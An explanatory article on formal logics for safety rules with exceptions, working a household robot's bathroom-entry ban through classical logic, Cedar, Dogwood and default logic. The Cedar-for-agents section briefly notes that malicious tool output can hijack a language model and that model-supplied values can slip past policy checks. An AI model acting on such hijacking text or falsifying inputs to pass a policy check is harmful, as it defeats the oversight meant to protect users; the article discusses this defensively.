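# Default logic, circumscription and answer set programming for safety rules with exceptions

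## What a rule with exceptions asks of a logic

Default logic, circumscription, autoepistemic logic and answer set programming are four formal languages for rules that normally hold but have exceptions. Artificial intelligence researchers developed them from the late 1970s onwards, at first to give computer programs some common sense. All four are non-monotonic, which means that a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) connects this family to defeasible inference, in which a reasoner draws a conclusion but may retract it given further information.

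When people state safety rules in ordinary speech, they say that something is normally forbidden, leave most of the exceptions unsaid, and add others after something has gone wrong. Human readers fill in the unstated exceptions, but a machine needs a language in which "normally" and "unless" have an exact meaning.

The need is clearest in proposals to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee covers only the specification as written, not what its writer had in mind. If the specification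 flatly bans entering occupied bathrooms, a robot satisfies it by waiting outside while a person lies injured on the floor, and violates it by going in to help.

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a household robot for people who need support at home. Its specification, still in ordinary English, is that the robot should navigate safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them. For self-driving cars they go further and propose a "rulebook", a set of rules with an ordering among them. They leave open which formalism each rule should use, and the four exception languages are candidates.

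### The bathroom rule

A robot that helps a frail person at home might normally be forbidden to enter the bathroom while somebody is in there. If the occupant has fallen, the ban lapses so that the robot can go in and help. If a carer is already in the room, the ban returns, since the occupant has help and still has a claim to privacy. The fall is an exception, a condition under which the rule does not apply. The carer's presence is a counter-exception, which cancels the exception and restores the rule.

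Four atoms, that is, simple statements that are either true or false, are enough to express this:

- `occupied`: somebody is in the bathroom
- `fallen`: the occupant has fallen
- `carer`: a carer is in the bathroom with the occupant
- `forbidden`: the robot may not enter

Three cases fix what any formal version of the rule has to deliver.

| Case | Known facts | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `occupied` | forbidden |
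| 2 | `occupied`, `fallen` | not forbidden |
| 3 | `occupied`, `fallen`, `carer` | forbidden |

Each row adds facts to the previous one without removing any, yet the verdict changes twice. In the first row, the robot has neither a report of a fall nor confirmation that the occupant is on her feet, but it must still reach a verdict. In the second row, it similarly lacks information about the carer.

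A fall does not show that the bathroom ban was a bad rule. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a general statement and a single case can clash. In a counter-example, the general statement is false, as when pupils are said to reach the school only by bus or train, but Bob arrives by car. In the second kind of clash, the record of the case is wrong, as when a student's card number is supposed to be unique but also belongs to somebody else. In a true exception, both are correct, as when students have no salary but Eve, a doctoral student, has a bursary. The fall is a true exception to the ban, so a suitable logic has to allow both to hold without contradiction.

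A default is a rule whose conclusion one draws unless something known blocks it. The lecture slides *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and ASP* distinguish several kinds, including statistical defaults (most students know CPR) and conventional ones (stop for a red light). In the bathroom ban, which is conventional, "normally" does not refer to a frequency. The ban would bind the robot just as much in a house where the occupant fell every week, so an estimate of how often people fall could not replace it.

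### Why classical logic keeps the first verdict

The obvious way to write the ban in classical logic is `occupied → forbidden`, with the arrow for "if ... then". Writing ⊢ for "proves", the trouble takes two lines:

```
occupied,          occupied → forbidden   ⊢   forbidden
occupied, fallen,  occupied → forbidden   ⊢   forbidden
```

The second line holds because the proof in the first line still works. The extra premise `fallen` sits unused beside it.

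Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Γ proves α, then Γ together with any further premises Δ also proves α. John McCarthy gives a short argument for this in *Circumscription* (1980). A proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences, so it remains a proof when premises are added. The same holds for truth. A model of some premises is a situation in which they are all true, and a conclusion follows from them if it is true in every model. Every model of the larger set of premises is also a model of the smaller set, so whatever follows from the smaller set also follows from the larger.

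Rewording the rule does not help, because any classical sentences that yield `forbidden` from `occupied` alone also yield it from `occupied` and `fallen` together. Suppose the rule's author adds the exception as a separate sentence, `fallen → ¬forbidden`, where ¬ means "it is false that". Then case 2 yields both that the robot may not enter and that it may. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the whole rule set becomes useless exactly when somebody needs help.

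She can avoid the contradiction by building the exception into the ban: `occupied ∧ ¬fallen → forbidden`, where ∧ means "and". But this version gives no verdict in case 1, because no available premise says that the occupant has not fallen. Raymond Reiter's 1978 survey *On Reasoning by Default* describes the same problem with birds. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, a rule that birds other than penguins and ostriches fly does not prove that Tweety flies, because we would first have to prove that Tweety is neither a penguin nor an ostrich.

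### The closed-world assumption and default negation

In daily life people supply the missing premise without noticing. Reiter gives the example of a traveller who checks an airline schedule for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none, and concludes that there is none. The schedule contains only positive information, so its readers apply what Reiter calls the closed-world assumption, which takes a statement to be false if it does not follow from the recorded information. This is practical because the flights that do not exist (Vancouver to Moscow, Toronto to Bombay) vastly outnumber those that do, and no airline could print them all. A household log likewise lists the falls that happened, not every minute in which nobody fell.

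The assumption makes reasoning non-monotonic. When the airline adds a flight, the conclusion that there was none no longer follows, even though nobody has deleted anything from the schedule.

It also presumes perfect knowledge of the subject, as Reiter stressed. If the compilers of the schedule did not know whether a direct flight to Chicago existed, the blank would still be read as "no". The same problem is more serious in the bathroom, where a missing fall report becomes "no fall" whether the floor sensor detected nothing or had a flat battery. Reiter also argued that negative knowledge is unnecessary for answering questions but still needed to catch faulty updates. If the log places the same carer in the bathroom and at the shops at the same time, only a rule that she cannot be in two places at once will expose the mistake.

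Default negation applies the idea behind the closed-world assumption to conditions chosen by a rule's author, rather than to a whole body of information. The expression `not p` means that p cannot be derived from the available facts and rules. A first version of the ban, still without the carer, is then `forbidden` if `occupied` and `not fallen`.

In classical logic, "if somebody is in there and has not fallen, entry is forbidden" means the same as "if somebody is in there, then either she has fallen or entry is forbidden". Given `occupied`, two smallest situations satisfy that sentence, one with `occupied` and `forbidden`, the other with `occupied` and `fallen`. Classical logic gives no reason to prefer the first. Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, explains the preference, in an example of the same form, by treating rules as devices for generating atoms. The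 known fact generates `occupied`. No fact or rule has `fallen` as its conclusion, so every attempt to generate it fails. The condition `not fallen` therefore holds, and the rule generates `forbidden`. If the fact `fallen` is added, the condition fails and nothing else generates `forbidden`, so the ban no longer follows. Programmers call this reading negation as failure.

In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, Gelfond and Lifschitz interpret a negated condition as expressing that the program "gives no grounds for believing in" the atom. So `not fallen` describes the robot's information and doesn't directly describe the person in the bathroom. Recording that somebody has checked and found her standing requires strong negation, written `-fallen`. The verdict "not forbidden" in case 2 is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that entry is provably allowed, or only that a ban can't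 be proved.

### Where the four languages came from

Each of the four languages departs from classical logic in a different way. McCarthy's circumscription (1980) leaves the logic alone and adds a "rule of conjecture", which assumes that a predicate applies only to the things it must apply to given the known facts. He preferred not to modify logic because the many tempting modifications would be hard to keep compatible. Default logic adds rules of inference that permit a conclusion as long as certain statements are consistent with everything else believed. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979; journal version 1980) treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may well overturn. Autoepistemic logic adds an operator for "it is believed that" to the language. Moore designed it, in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985), to model an ideally rational agent,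 after finding that McDermott and Doyle's earlier non-monotonic logics did not quite capture the intuitions behind them. Answer set programming, the fourth language, grew out of programming. Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed in Marseille in 1972, already had default negation, but its users lacked a general account of what it meant. Gelfond and Lifschitz supplied one in 1988 with stable models, also known as answer sets, and by 1999 other researchers had built a style of programming on them. Its rules look like classical conditionals, but a rule justifies its conclusion only when its conditions hold, and an atom that no rule justifies is left out of the answer set.

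The languages are closely related. Lifschitz recounts that in 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux translated Prolog-style rules into default logic, while Michael Gelfond translated them into autoepistemic logic, and that both translations pick out the same preferred models as the 1988 definition. These three languages should therefore give the same verdict on a rule as simple as the bathroom ban.

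### What a chooser has to find out

Sacco and colleagues consider it hard to choose among such systems when modelling a particular domain, because each system rests on its own assumptions, often unstated. They compare what the closed-world assumption, circumscription, default logic and autoepistemic logic each imply about the nature of exceptions, but they do not cover answer set programming. People who write safety rules will also have more practical questions.

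Suppose the family decides that the robot may also enter when a pipe has burst. Ideally, somebody can add a line and leave the ban unchanged. In a worse case, she has to revise the ban and perhaps other rules that rely on it. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and ASP* warns that a rule that lists all its exceptions in its own text can become cumbersome and error-prone. An inspector will also care whether exceptions are explicitly marked. In circumscription they have their own predicate, so she can query it for all the abnormal cases. According to Sacco and colleagues, exceptions stay implicit in default logic and autoepistemic logic, so she has to search for cases that meet the rule's main condition but fail its test for normality.

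When a fact is missing, a rule can fail closed, forbidding the action, or fail open, allowing it. If someone may have fallen behind a closed door, neither is obviously the safe choice. McCarthy discusses a safety rule that shows the difficulty: if a train may be on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them. The possibility of a train should stop a walker from crossing, but it should not make her believe that a train is there. She may be hoping to catch it at the station on the other side, and would then give up, thinking she was too late. McCarthy conceded that circumscription, which does not deal with possibility directly, might not handle this case completely satisfactorily.

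Defaults can also conflict. If the robot has another default that sends it into any room with a smoke alarm sounding, the two rules will conflict when an alarm sounds in a bathroom. In 1978 Reiter described a pair of defaults in which A follows unless B is deducible, and B follows unless A is. The result depends on which rule is applied first, and he called such behaviour clearly unacceptable. Anyone choosing a language needs to know whether conflicting rules produce both outcomes or only one, and whether the author can set a priority between them.

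How hard a default is to apply depends on how much the rules can express. To apply one, a machine must establish that something does *not* follow from everything else it has. Reiter pointed out that no general procedure can do this for first-order logic, which includes "for all" and "there is". The bathroom rule poses no difficulty because its four atoms allow only sixteen combinations of true and false, but each added atom doubles that number.

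Finally, a program has to run the rules. In 1980 McCarthy admitted that most general-purpose theorem provers could not properly handle the formulas that circumscription produces. Prolog was available, but Lifschitz explains that it usually goes into an infinite loop on a pair of rules like Reiter's. An answer set solver stops and lists both answer sets.

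## Listing the exceptions in classical logic

Classical logic can express the bathroom rule after all, provided that its author writes every exception into the formula:

```
forbidden ↔ occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer)
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". Entry is forbidden exactly when somebody is in the bathroom, unless she has fallen and has no carer with her. The bracket contains the exception, and `¬carer` inside it expresses the counter-exception.

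Given a complete description of the room, the formula always determines whether entry is forbidden. The three atoms on its right-hand side have eight combinations of truth values. Entry is forbidden in three and allowed in five, the four with nobody in the bathroom and the one with an unattended fall. But the three test cases describe the room only partially, and two of them need an extra fact before the formula determines an answer.

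| Case | Known facts | Extra fact needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `occupied` | `¬fallen` | forbidden |
| 2 | `occupied`, `fallen` | `¬carer` | not forbidden |
| 3 | `occupied`, `fallen`, `carer` | none | forbidden |

A floor sensor that always reports "fallen" or "not fallen" could supply the extra fact in case 1. So could a program that fills every blank in the record with "false" before the logic runs. That program applies the closed-world assumption outside the formula, so a person who inspects only the formula will not find it.

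### Why the rule needs its "only if" half

The double arrow combines two conditionals:

```
occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer) → forbidden
forbidden → occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer)
```

Someone who thinks of safety rules as bans might write only the first line. In case 2 its condition is false, even with `¬carer` supplied, and a conditional with a false condition leaves its conclusion open. The robot may therefore enter in some models but not in others, and the same is true for an empty bathroom. No facts about the room could prove that entry is allowed, because the first line is still true if entry is always forbidden. A robot that enters whenever it fails to prove a ban would get case 2 right, but only by using default negation, which the formula does not contain.

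The second line rules out any other reason for the ban, so `¬forbidden` follows whenever the right-hand side is false. Logicians call the combined formula a completion because it treats the listed ways of reaching a conclusion as the only ones.

This makes the formula a claim about the whole rule book. Suppose another author adds a ban on wet floors, `wet → forbidden`. When the bathroom is empty and wet, the old formula proves that the robot may enter and the new one proves that it may not. To avoid the contradiction, she has to open the old formula and add her ban there, with ∨ for "or":

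```
forbidden ↔ (occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer)) ∨ wet
```

### What ten exceptions cost

The length of the list depends heavily on its layout. In a flat layout, each rule is a row of conditions followed by a conclusion, and each condition is an atom or its negation. The bathroom ban then takes two rules, because the exception can fail in two ways:

```
occupied ∧ ¬fallen → forbidden
occupied ∧ carer → forbidden
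```

Suppose the ban has ten exceptions, each with two conditions, `a1` and `b1` for the first, up to `a10` and `b10`. The ban holds when all ten exceptions fail. Each can fail in two ways, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and every combination needs its own rule with eleven conditions. None of these rules is redundant, because if exactly one condition of each pair is true, only one of the 1,024 rules applies. An eleventh exception would double the list to 2,048. With three conditions per exception, ten exceptions would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules.

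Giving each exception a name avoids all this:

```
e1 ↔ a1 ∧ b1
...
e10 ↔ a10 ∧ b10
forbidden ↔ occupied ∧ ¬e1 ∧ ... ∧ ¬e10
```

That takes eleven lines for ten exceptions, and each further exception adds one. The explosion in the number of rules comes from the flat layout, so it is unfair to say that classical logic needs thousands of rules unless names are unavailable. Flat rules also cause no explosion when they state permissions, since eleven of them cover every case in which the robot may enter, one for an empty bathroom and one for each exception.

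Even when the exceptions are named, someone still has to edit the ban. A separate line for a burst pipe, `burst → ¬forbidden`, would contradict the ban, as the separate line for a fall did, so `∧ ¬burst` has to be added to the ban itself. Monotonicity guarantees that old conclusions still follow when premises are added, but this edit removes the old ban as a premise, so anyone who proved something from it has to check the proof again.

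The edit also makes the ban harder to prove, because the robot must now establish `¬burst` as well, which requires a leak sensor or someone who can confirm that no pipe has burst.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy argued in *Circumscription* that such a list has no natural end. He called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Even if an author added requirements until the rule was almost impossible to apply, a reader could still think of another. For the bathroom rule, the next exception might be a fire, or an occupant who calls the robot in because she has run out of towels.

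This is a good argument against having to prove that no exception applies before using a rule. The exception languages remove that requirement and often let an author add an exception in a single line.

Exception languages do not supply exceptions that nobody has thought of. If the family never considered a burst pipe, the ban keeps the robot outside while the water rises, whether it is written in default logic or classical logic. The case for an exception language therefore depends on how often people will need to repair the rules and how many facts will be missing when the robot uses them.

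### Cedar, a classical language in service

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses a language called Cedar to decide who may do what in its products. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe the design. Each policy either permits or forbids. Its scope specifies a principal (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource, and it may carry conditions under the headings `when` and `unless`. To evaluate a policy, Cedar turns it into one true-or-false expression, in which the `when` conditions stand as written and the `unless` conditions are negated. It allows a request if at least one permit policy is true and no forbid policy is. Writing P for the permit expressions and F for the forbid expressions, the whole policy set amounts to a single classical formula:

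```
allowed ↔ (P1 ∨ ... ∨ Pm) ∧ ¬(F1 ∨ ... ∨ Fn)
```

The bathroom rule takes two policies:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Enter", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Enter", resource)
when   { context.occupied }
unless { context.fallen && !context.carer };
```

Here `&&` means "and", `!` means "not", and `context` holds the facts that come with the request. In case 1 the context records an occupant, no fall and no carer. The forbid policy applies, so Cedar denies entry. In case 2 the `unless` clause is true, so the forbid policy doesn't apply and Cedar allows entry under the general permission. In case 3 the carer's presence makes the `unless` clause false, so the forbid policy applies again and Cedar denies entry.

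Suppose the family now writes the burst pipe as a policy of its own, a `permit` with the condition `when { context.burst }`. It has no effect while somebody is in the bathroom, because in Cedar a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. Another forbid policy would not help either, since it could only lead to more denials. The exception has to go into the `unless` clause of the existing ban:

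```
unless { (context.fallen && !context.carer) || context.burst };
```

Forbid policies deliberately override permissions because Cutler and colleagues want them to work as guardrails that hold regardless of what permissions other people add later. Separate policies can therefore make exceptions to a permission but not to a prohibition.

An author can avoid this by leaving out the forbid policy and relying on Cedar's default, which denies any request that no policy permits. One permit policy then covers an empty bathroom, another covers an unattended fall, and a third can be added for the burst pipe without changing the first two. But the ban is then only an absence of permission, so if somebody later allows the robot to vacuum every room in the house, it is also allowed to vacuum the bathroom while someone is in it.

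Default deny is a closed-world assumption, since it treats a permission that nobody has written as one that does not exist. It also makes Cedar's decisions non-monotonic in one respect, because adding a permit policy can turn a denial into an approval, even though each policy is an ordinary classical expression. Cedar applies default deny to all rules, so an author cannot reverse it for a rule where allowing would be the safer default. The closed-world assumption does not extend to facts. If a request omits `fallen`, the forbid policy raises an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores policies that raise errors.

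### What a solver and a proof assistant can check

Cedar's restrictions make it possible to check a policy set against all possible requests at once. Its symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values, such as numbers, strings and sets, that make a formula true. To compare two policy sets, the compiler builds a formula that is true only if the two sets give different answers to some request. If the solver finds such a request, the policy author gets it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the two sets are equivalent.

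Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this on a to-do list application. The original policies let every user create lists and view their own, but a separate forbid policy stops interns from creating lists. A rewritten version moves the restriction on interns into the general permission. The solver finds that Aaron, an intern, can no longer view his own lists, because the rewritten condition blocks both actions. Anyone who edits an exception into an existing rule can make the same mistake, and in Cedar every exception to a forbid policy requires such an edit.

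The translation is sound and complete, meaning that the solver reports a difference exactly when one exists. It is also decidable, so some procedure always reaches an answer. To achieve this, the designers left out general loops and limited how the compiler encodes groups. Teams can belong to other teams, but two teams cannot contain each other. A formula applying this rule to all teams would make the problem undecidable, so the compiler includes the rule only for the teams and other items that the policies refer to. Encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the example policies. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were working on a computer-checked proof. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a toolkit that AWS has also released for such checks.

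For the rest of the language, Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved seven properties of it. Any true forbid policy leads to a denial, a request without a true permit policy is denied, and every approved request has at least one true permit policy. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result, and evaluation always terminates. Cedar can safely skip policies irrelevant to a request, and a policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a person with a number.

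The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. The software that customers run is separate, with about 15,700 lines of Rust, and the team compares it with the model by running millions of random inputs through both. The team found four bugs in the validator while writing the proofs, and random testing uncovered 21 more in various components. The testing is strong evidence that the software matches the model, but it doesn't prove it. The seven properties also don't concern any particular customer's rules, so a bathroom policy that omits the burst-pipe exception satisfies all of them.

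Cutler and colleagues also measured speed, on three example applications with randomly generated inputs. Cedar answered requests 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships between users and resources. It was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, which is based on Datalog, a database relative of Prolog. Most of the team worked at AWS, and they compared the languages on authorization tasks, which they had built Cedar to handle. The figures do not show how default logic or answer set programming would perform on the same rules. The ratios hardly matter for a household robot, because application developers typically report delays of under a millisecond with Cedar, according to AWS in *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

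### Cedar as a fence around AI agents

AWS now applies the same language to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service on 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools uses Cedar policies to decide whether to allow each tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check is at the gateway because malicious text in a tool's output can hijack a model, so the model must be treated as untrusted.

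In one of its examples, an agent may apply a bulk discount when a platinum customer orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. Cedar can reject a forbidden value, but it cannot check whether a permitted value is true. The bathroom policy has the same weakness if the robot's language model fills in `fallen`. A false report of a fall would open the door, so that fact should come from the sensor.

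Administrators can write their rules in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The service first checks that the translation refers to tools and inputs that exist. A solver then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. One faulty policy in AWS's post requires a customer to be gold and platinum at once, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or".

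The solver also checks for conflicts between policies. In another of the post's examples, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each seems reasonable alone, but the second forbids every refund the first permits. When the service detects such a conflict, it returns a description of the problem instead of attaching the policies.

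Conversely, an edit to an `unless` clause can look stricter but make the policy more permissive. In the post's example, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and the author narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The clause gets longer, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, but the author has to judge whether that was intended, since the analysis doesn't include her intent.

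NVIDIA is also adopting Cedar, for OpenShell, its software for confining agents to a restricted environment. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable policy comparison as one reason. AWS has gone further in automating rule writing. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes a preview service that drafts policies from a company's documents and logs, flags conflicts, and shows which recorded tool calls a proposed change would have blocked. That last feature is a practical way to look for missing exceptions, but only in situations that have already come up.

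### Dogwood and rules about the past

Cedar evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. It cannot express "the robot may enter if its fall detector raised an alarm in the last ten minutes" unless another program tracks the alarms. AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to support such rules. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but a Dogwood policy may add a `when temporal` clause about what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. Temporal clauses can also count earlier events or add up amounts.

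According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as another fact about the request. Forbid policies still override permit policies, so a policy author still has to write each exception into the forbid policy. The author also can't use the solver on temporal conditions, because Cedar's analysis tools do not support them. AWS gave this lack of support as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

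Rules that depend on earlier events can also fail in new ways. InfoQ recounts a case from AWS in which a policy caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000 and the agent sends three requests for $2,000 at once. If the policy adds up completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that it adds up requests instead blocks the third. Even then, the total restarts from zero in each new session, and the caller supplies the session identifier.

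Adding exceptions later can also interrupt running agents. According to the documentation, when somebody adds or changes a temporal policy, AgentCore ends all active sessions that depend on such policies, because their histories no longer match the rules. The agent has to start a new session with an empty history. A share sale approved ten minutes earlier would then need a new approval, and a robot under similar rules would have no record of the alarm that had just permitted it to enter.

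## Writing the rule in default logic

Default logic keeps classical logic for the facts and writes each default in three parts:

```
α : β / γ
```

A default rule allows the conclusion γ if α is known and β is consistent with everything else known. Logicians call α the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the conclusion. The justification is consistent as long as ¬β does not follow from what is known, so the rule can apply without a proof of β.

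The bathroom rule takes two defaults and one new atom, `exception`, which means that some exception to the ban applies:

```
occupied : forbidden ∧ ¬exception / forbidden
fallen : ¬carer / exception
```

The first default, the ban, forbids the robot to enter an occupied bathroom as long as it can consistently assume that the ban holds and no exception applies. The second, the fall default, makes a fall an exception unless a carer is known to be present. The counter-exception needs no rule of its own, because a known carer defeats the justification of the fall default.

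In a house with several bathrooms, the author can write `occupied(R)`, `forbidden(R)` and so on, where R is any room. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* treats a default written this way as a schema that stands for one default per room. If it were a single rule about all rooms at once, the ban would apply only when every room was occupied. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) makes the same point about the rule that birds fly, which under that reading would apply only if everything in the world were a bird.

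### Extensions as fixed points

Whether a default applies depends on what else the robot concludes, including conclusions that other defaults supply later. Reiter therefore defined acceptable sets of conclusions as wholes and called them extensions. The slides *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* give his condition in compact form. Take the facts W, the defaults D and any set of sentences S. Let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

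- contains W,
- contains every classical consequence of its own members, and
- contains the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite it contains, unless S contains the negation of one of that default's justifications.

A set E is an extension if E = Γ(E). To find one, one guesses a complete set of beliefs E and uses it only to remove the defaults that it blocks. Then one starts from the facts and applies the remaining defaults. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

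In case 2 the facts are `occupied` and `fallen`. Suppose we guess that the defaults add only `forbidden`. This guess blocks neither default, so the fall default adds `exception`, which is not in the guess, and the guess fails. If we instead guess that they add only `exception`, the guess contradicts the ban's justification, `forbidden ∧ ¬exception`, and blocks the ban. The fall default still applies and adds `exception`, so the result matches the guess.

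The condition also excludes beliefs that nothing supports. In case 1, where the only fact is `occupied`, she might guess `¬forbidden`. No fact or default yields `¬forbidden`, so the construction returns a smaller set than the guess, even though the guess blocks the ban and so appears consistent with both defaults.

### Extensions step by step

Antoniou considers the need to guess one of the most serious obstacles to using default logic. He describes an equivalent procedure, which he and Sperschneider introduced in 1994. It keeps a list *In* of current beliefs and a list *Out* of sentences that must never become beliefs.

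1. Put the facts and their classical consequences into *In*, and leave *Out* empty.
2. Choose an unused default whose prerequisite is in *In* and whose justification does not contradict *In*.
3. Add its conclusion to *In*, with everything that now follows, and add the negation of its justification to *Out*.
4. If *In* and *Out* share a sentence, an earlier assumption has proved false. Go back and try a different order.
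5. Otherwise repeat from step 2. When no unused default applies, *In* is an extension.

Case 2 shows why step 4 matters. If the robot applies the ban first, *In* gains `forbidden`, and *Out* gains the negation of `forbidden ∧ ¬exception`, which is equivalent to `¬forbidden ∨ exception`. Because nobody has reported a carer, the fall default still applies and adds `exception` to *In*. *In* now implies `¬forbidden ∨ exception`, which is in *Out*, so the attempt fails. If the robot applies the fall default first, the ban no longer passes its test and the procedure stops with an extension.

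| Case | Known facts | Default applied | Added to the facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `occupied` | ban | `forbidden` | forbidden |
| 2 | `occupied`, `fallen` | fall default | `exception` | not forbidden |
| 3 | `occupied`, `fallen`, `carer` | ban | `forbidden` | forbidden |

Each case has exactly one extension, and none of them needed an extra fact such as `¬fallen`, which the classical formula did.

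The extension in case 2 contains neither `forbidden` nor `¬forbidden`, so the action is not banned, but its permission cannot be proved. A third default, `exception : ¬forbidden / ¬forbidden`, would make the permission provable. The classical conditional `exception → ¬forbidden` would give the same verdicts in the three cases, but it fails if the house also has the classical ban `wet → forbidden`. A fall on a wet floor then forces the robot to conclude both `forbidden` and `¬forbidden`, and no extension exists. With the default version, the wet-floor ban blocks the default, and the robot concludes only `forbidden`.

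The burst pipe exception requires one more default, `burst : exception / exception`, and the ban is unchanged. A carer's presence does not cancel this exception, because `¬carer` appears only in the fall default.

### A shorter version that invents a carer

The atom `exception` can look like clutter. An author might leave it out and write the ban as a plain default, with the exception as a strict rule, that is, an ordinary classical conditional:

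```
occupied : forbidden / forbidden
fallen ∧ ¬carer → ¬forbidden
```

Antoniou uses this pattern for a rule of German law. His default is that a foreigner who has committed a crime is normally expelled, and the strict rule `politicalRefugee → ¬expel` provides the exception. Once the person is known to be a political refugee, the default no longer applies.

In the bathroom the pattern breaks down in case 2, with `occupied` and `fallen` known and no information about a carer:

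1. The strict rule needs `¬carer`. Nobody has proved it, so `¬forbidden` does not follow.
2. Nothing contradicts `forbidden`, so the default adds it.
3. In classical logic the strict rule is equivalent to `forbidden → ¬fallen ∨ carer`.
4. `forbidden` and `fallen` are both in the set, so `carer` follows.

The only extension contains `forbidden` and `carer`. The robot stays outside while the occupant lies on the floor, and it also concludes that somebody is looking after her. If another rule requires it to phone for help when a person has fallen and no carer is there, it will not phone.

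Two features of classical logic combine to cause this. Classical logic requires `¬carer` to be proved, but the author meant it to be assumed. A classical conditional also works backwards, so "not a" follows from "if a then c" and "not c". *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic* (2013) contrasts such conditionals with inference rules, which yield c from a but never "not a" from "not c". Defaults also work in only one direction. The expulsion rule allows the backward step too. Given only that someone is a foreigner and has committed a crime, it yields both that he should be expelled and that he is not a political refugee, even though nobody has checked whether he is one.

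Ordinary testing may miss the mistake because the short version gives the expected verdicts in cases 1 and 3, and also in case 2 if the test record includes `¬carer`. The false carer appears only when the record is incomplete.

Turning the strict rule into the default `fallen : ¬forbidden ∧ ¬carer / ¬forbidden` removes the false carer, but case 2 then has two extensions, one with the ban and one without, because each default blocks the other. The original pair is the better choice, because `¬exception` in the justification of the ban makes the exception prevail.

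### What normal defaults guarantee

A default is normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion, as in `occupied : forbidden / forbidden`. It is seminormal, as defined by the summer school ESSLLI (2015), if its justification entails its conclusion. The justification can then include an extra condition, such as `¬exception` in the ban. The fall default is neither normal nor seminormal, because `¬carer` does not entail `exception`. The seminormal version `fallen : exception ∧ ¬carer / exception` gives the same three verdicts.

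Reiter gave a complete proof theory for a very large class of common defaults and showed how to connect it to a theorem prover. He also proved that an extension always exists for normal defaults. This follows from step 4 of the procedure. Applying a normal default adds its own assumption to the beliefs, so any later default that contradicted that assumption would fail its consistency test, and no attempt has to be abandoned.

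The other guarantee is semi-monotonicity. If we add normal defaults to a set of normal defaults, each extension of the original set is contained in some extension of the larger set, which may also include further conclusions.

This second guarantee has both benefits and drawbacks for safety rules. Suppose the ban is a normal default and the facts are `occupied` and `fallen`. With no other rules, the only extension contains `forbidden`. If the author then adds more normal defaults, she can create another extension in which entry is allowed, but some extension will still contain `forbidden`. To remove it from every extension, she needs a strict rule, a priority or a default that is not normal. Antoniou notes that some researchers consider semi-monotonicity undesirable.

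His own example of the limits of normal defaults is Bill, a high-school dropout. Dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, so two normal defaults let us conclude that Bill has a job. Adding `¬dropout` to the justification of the second default blocks this conclusion and makes that default seminormal. Adding `¬dropout` to the prerequisite instead would not help, because we would then have to prove that an adult is not a dropout before presuming that he has a job.

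Both guarantees fail without normal defaults. If the family wants the robot to summon the carer after an unattended fall, someone might write `fallen : ¬carer / carer`. This default assumes that no carer is there and concludes that one is. In case 2 its conclusion contradicts its assumption, so the rule set loses its only extension. In cases 1 and 3 the default never applies, so the rule set seems to work until somebody falls with nobody there. The mistake is to use one atom for the carer's presence both before and after the call.

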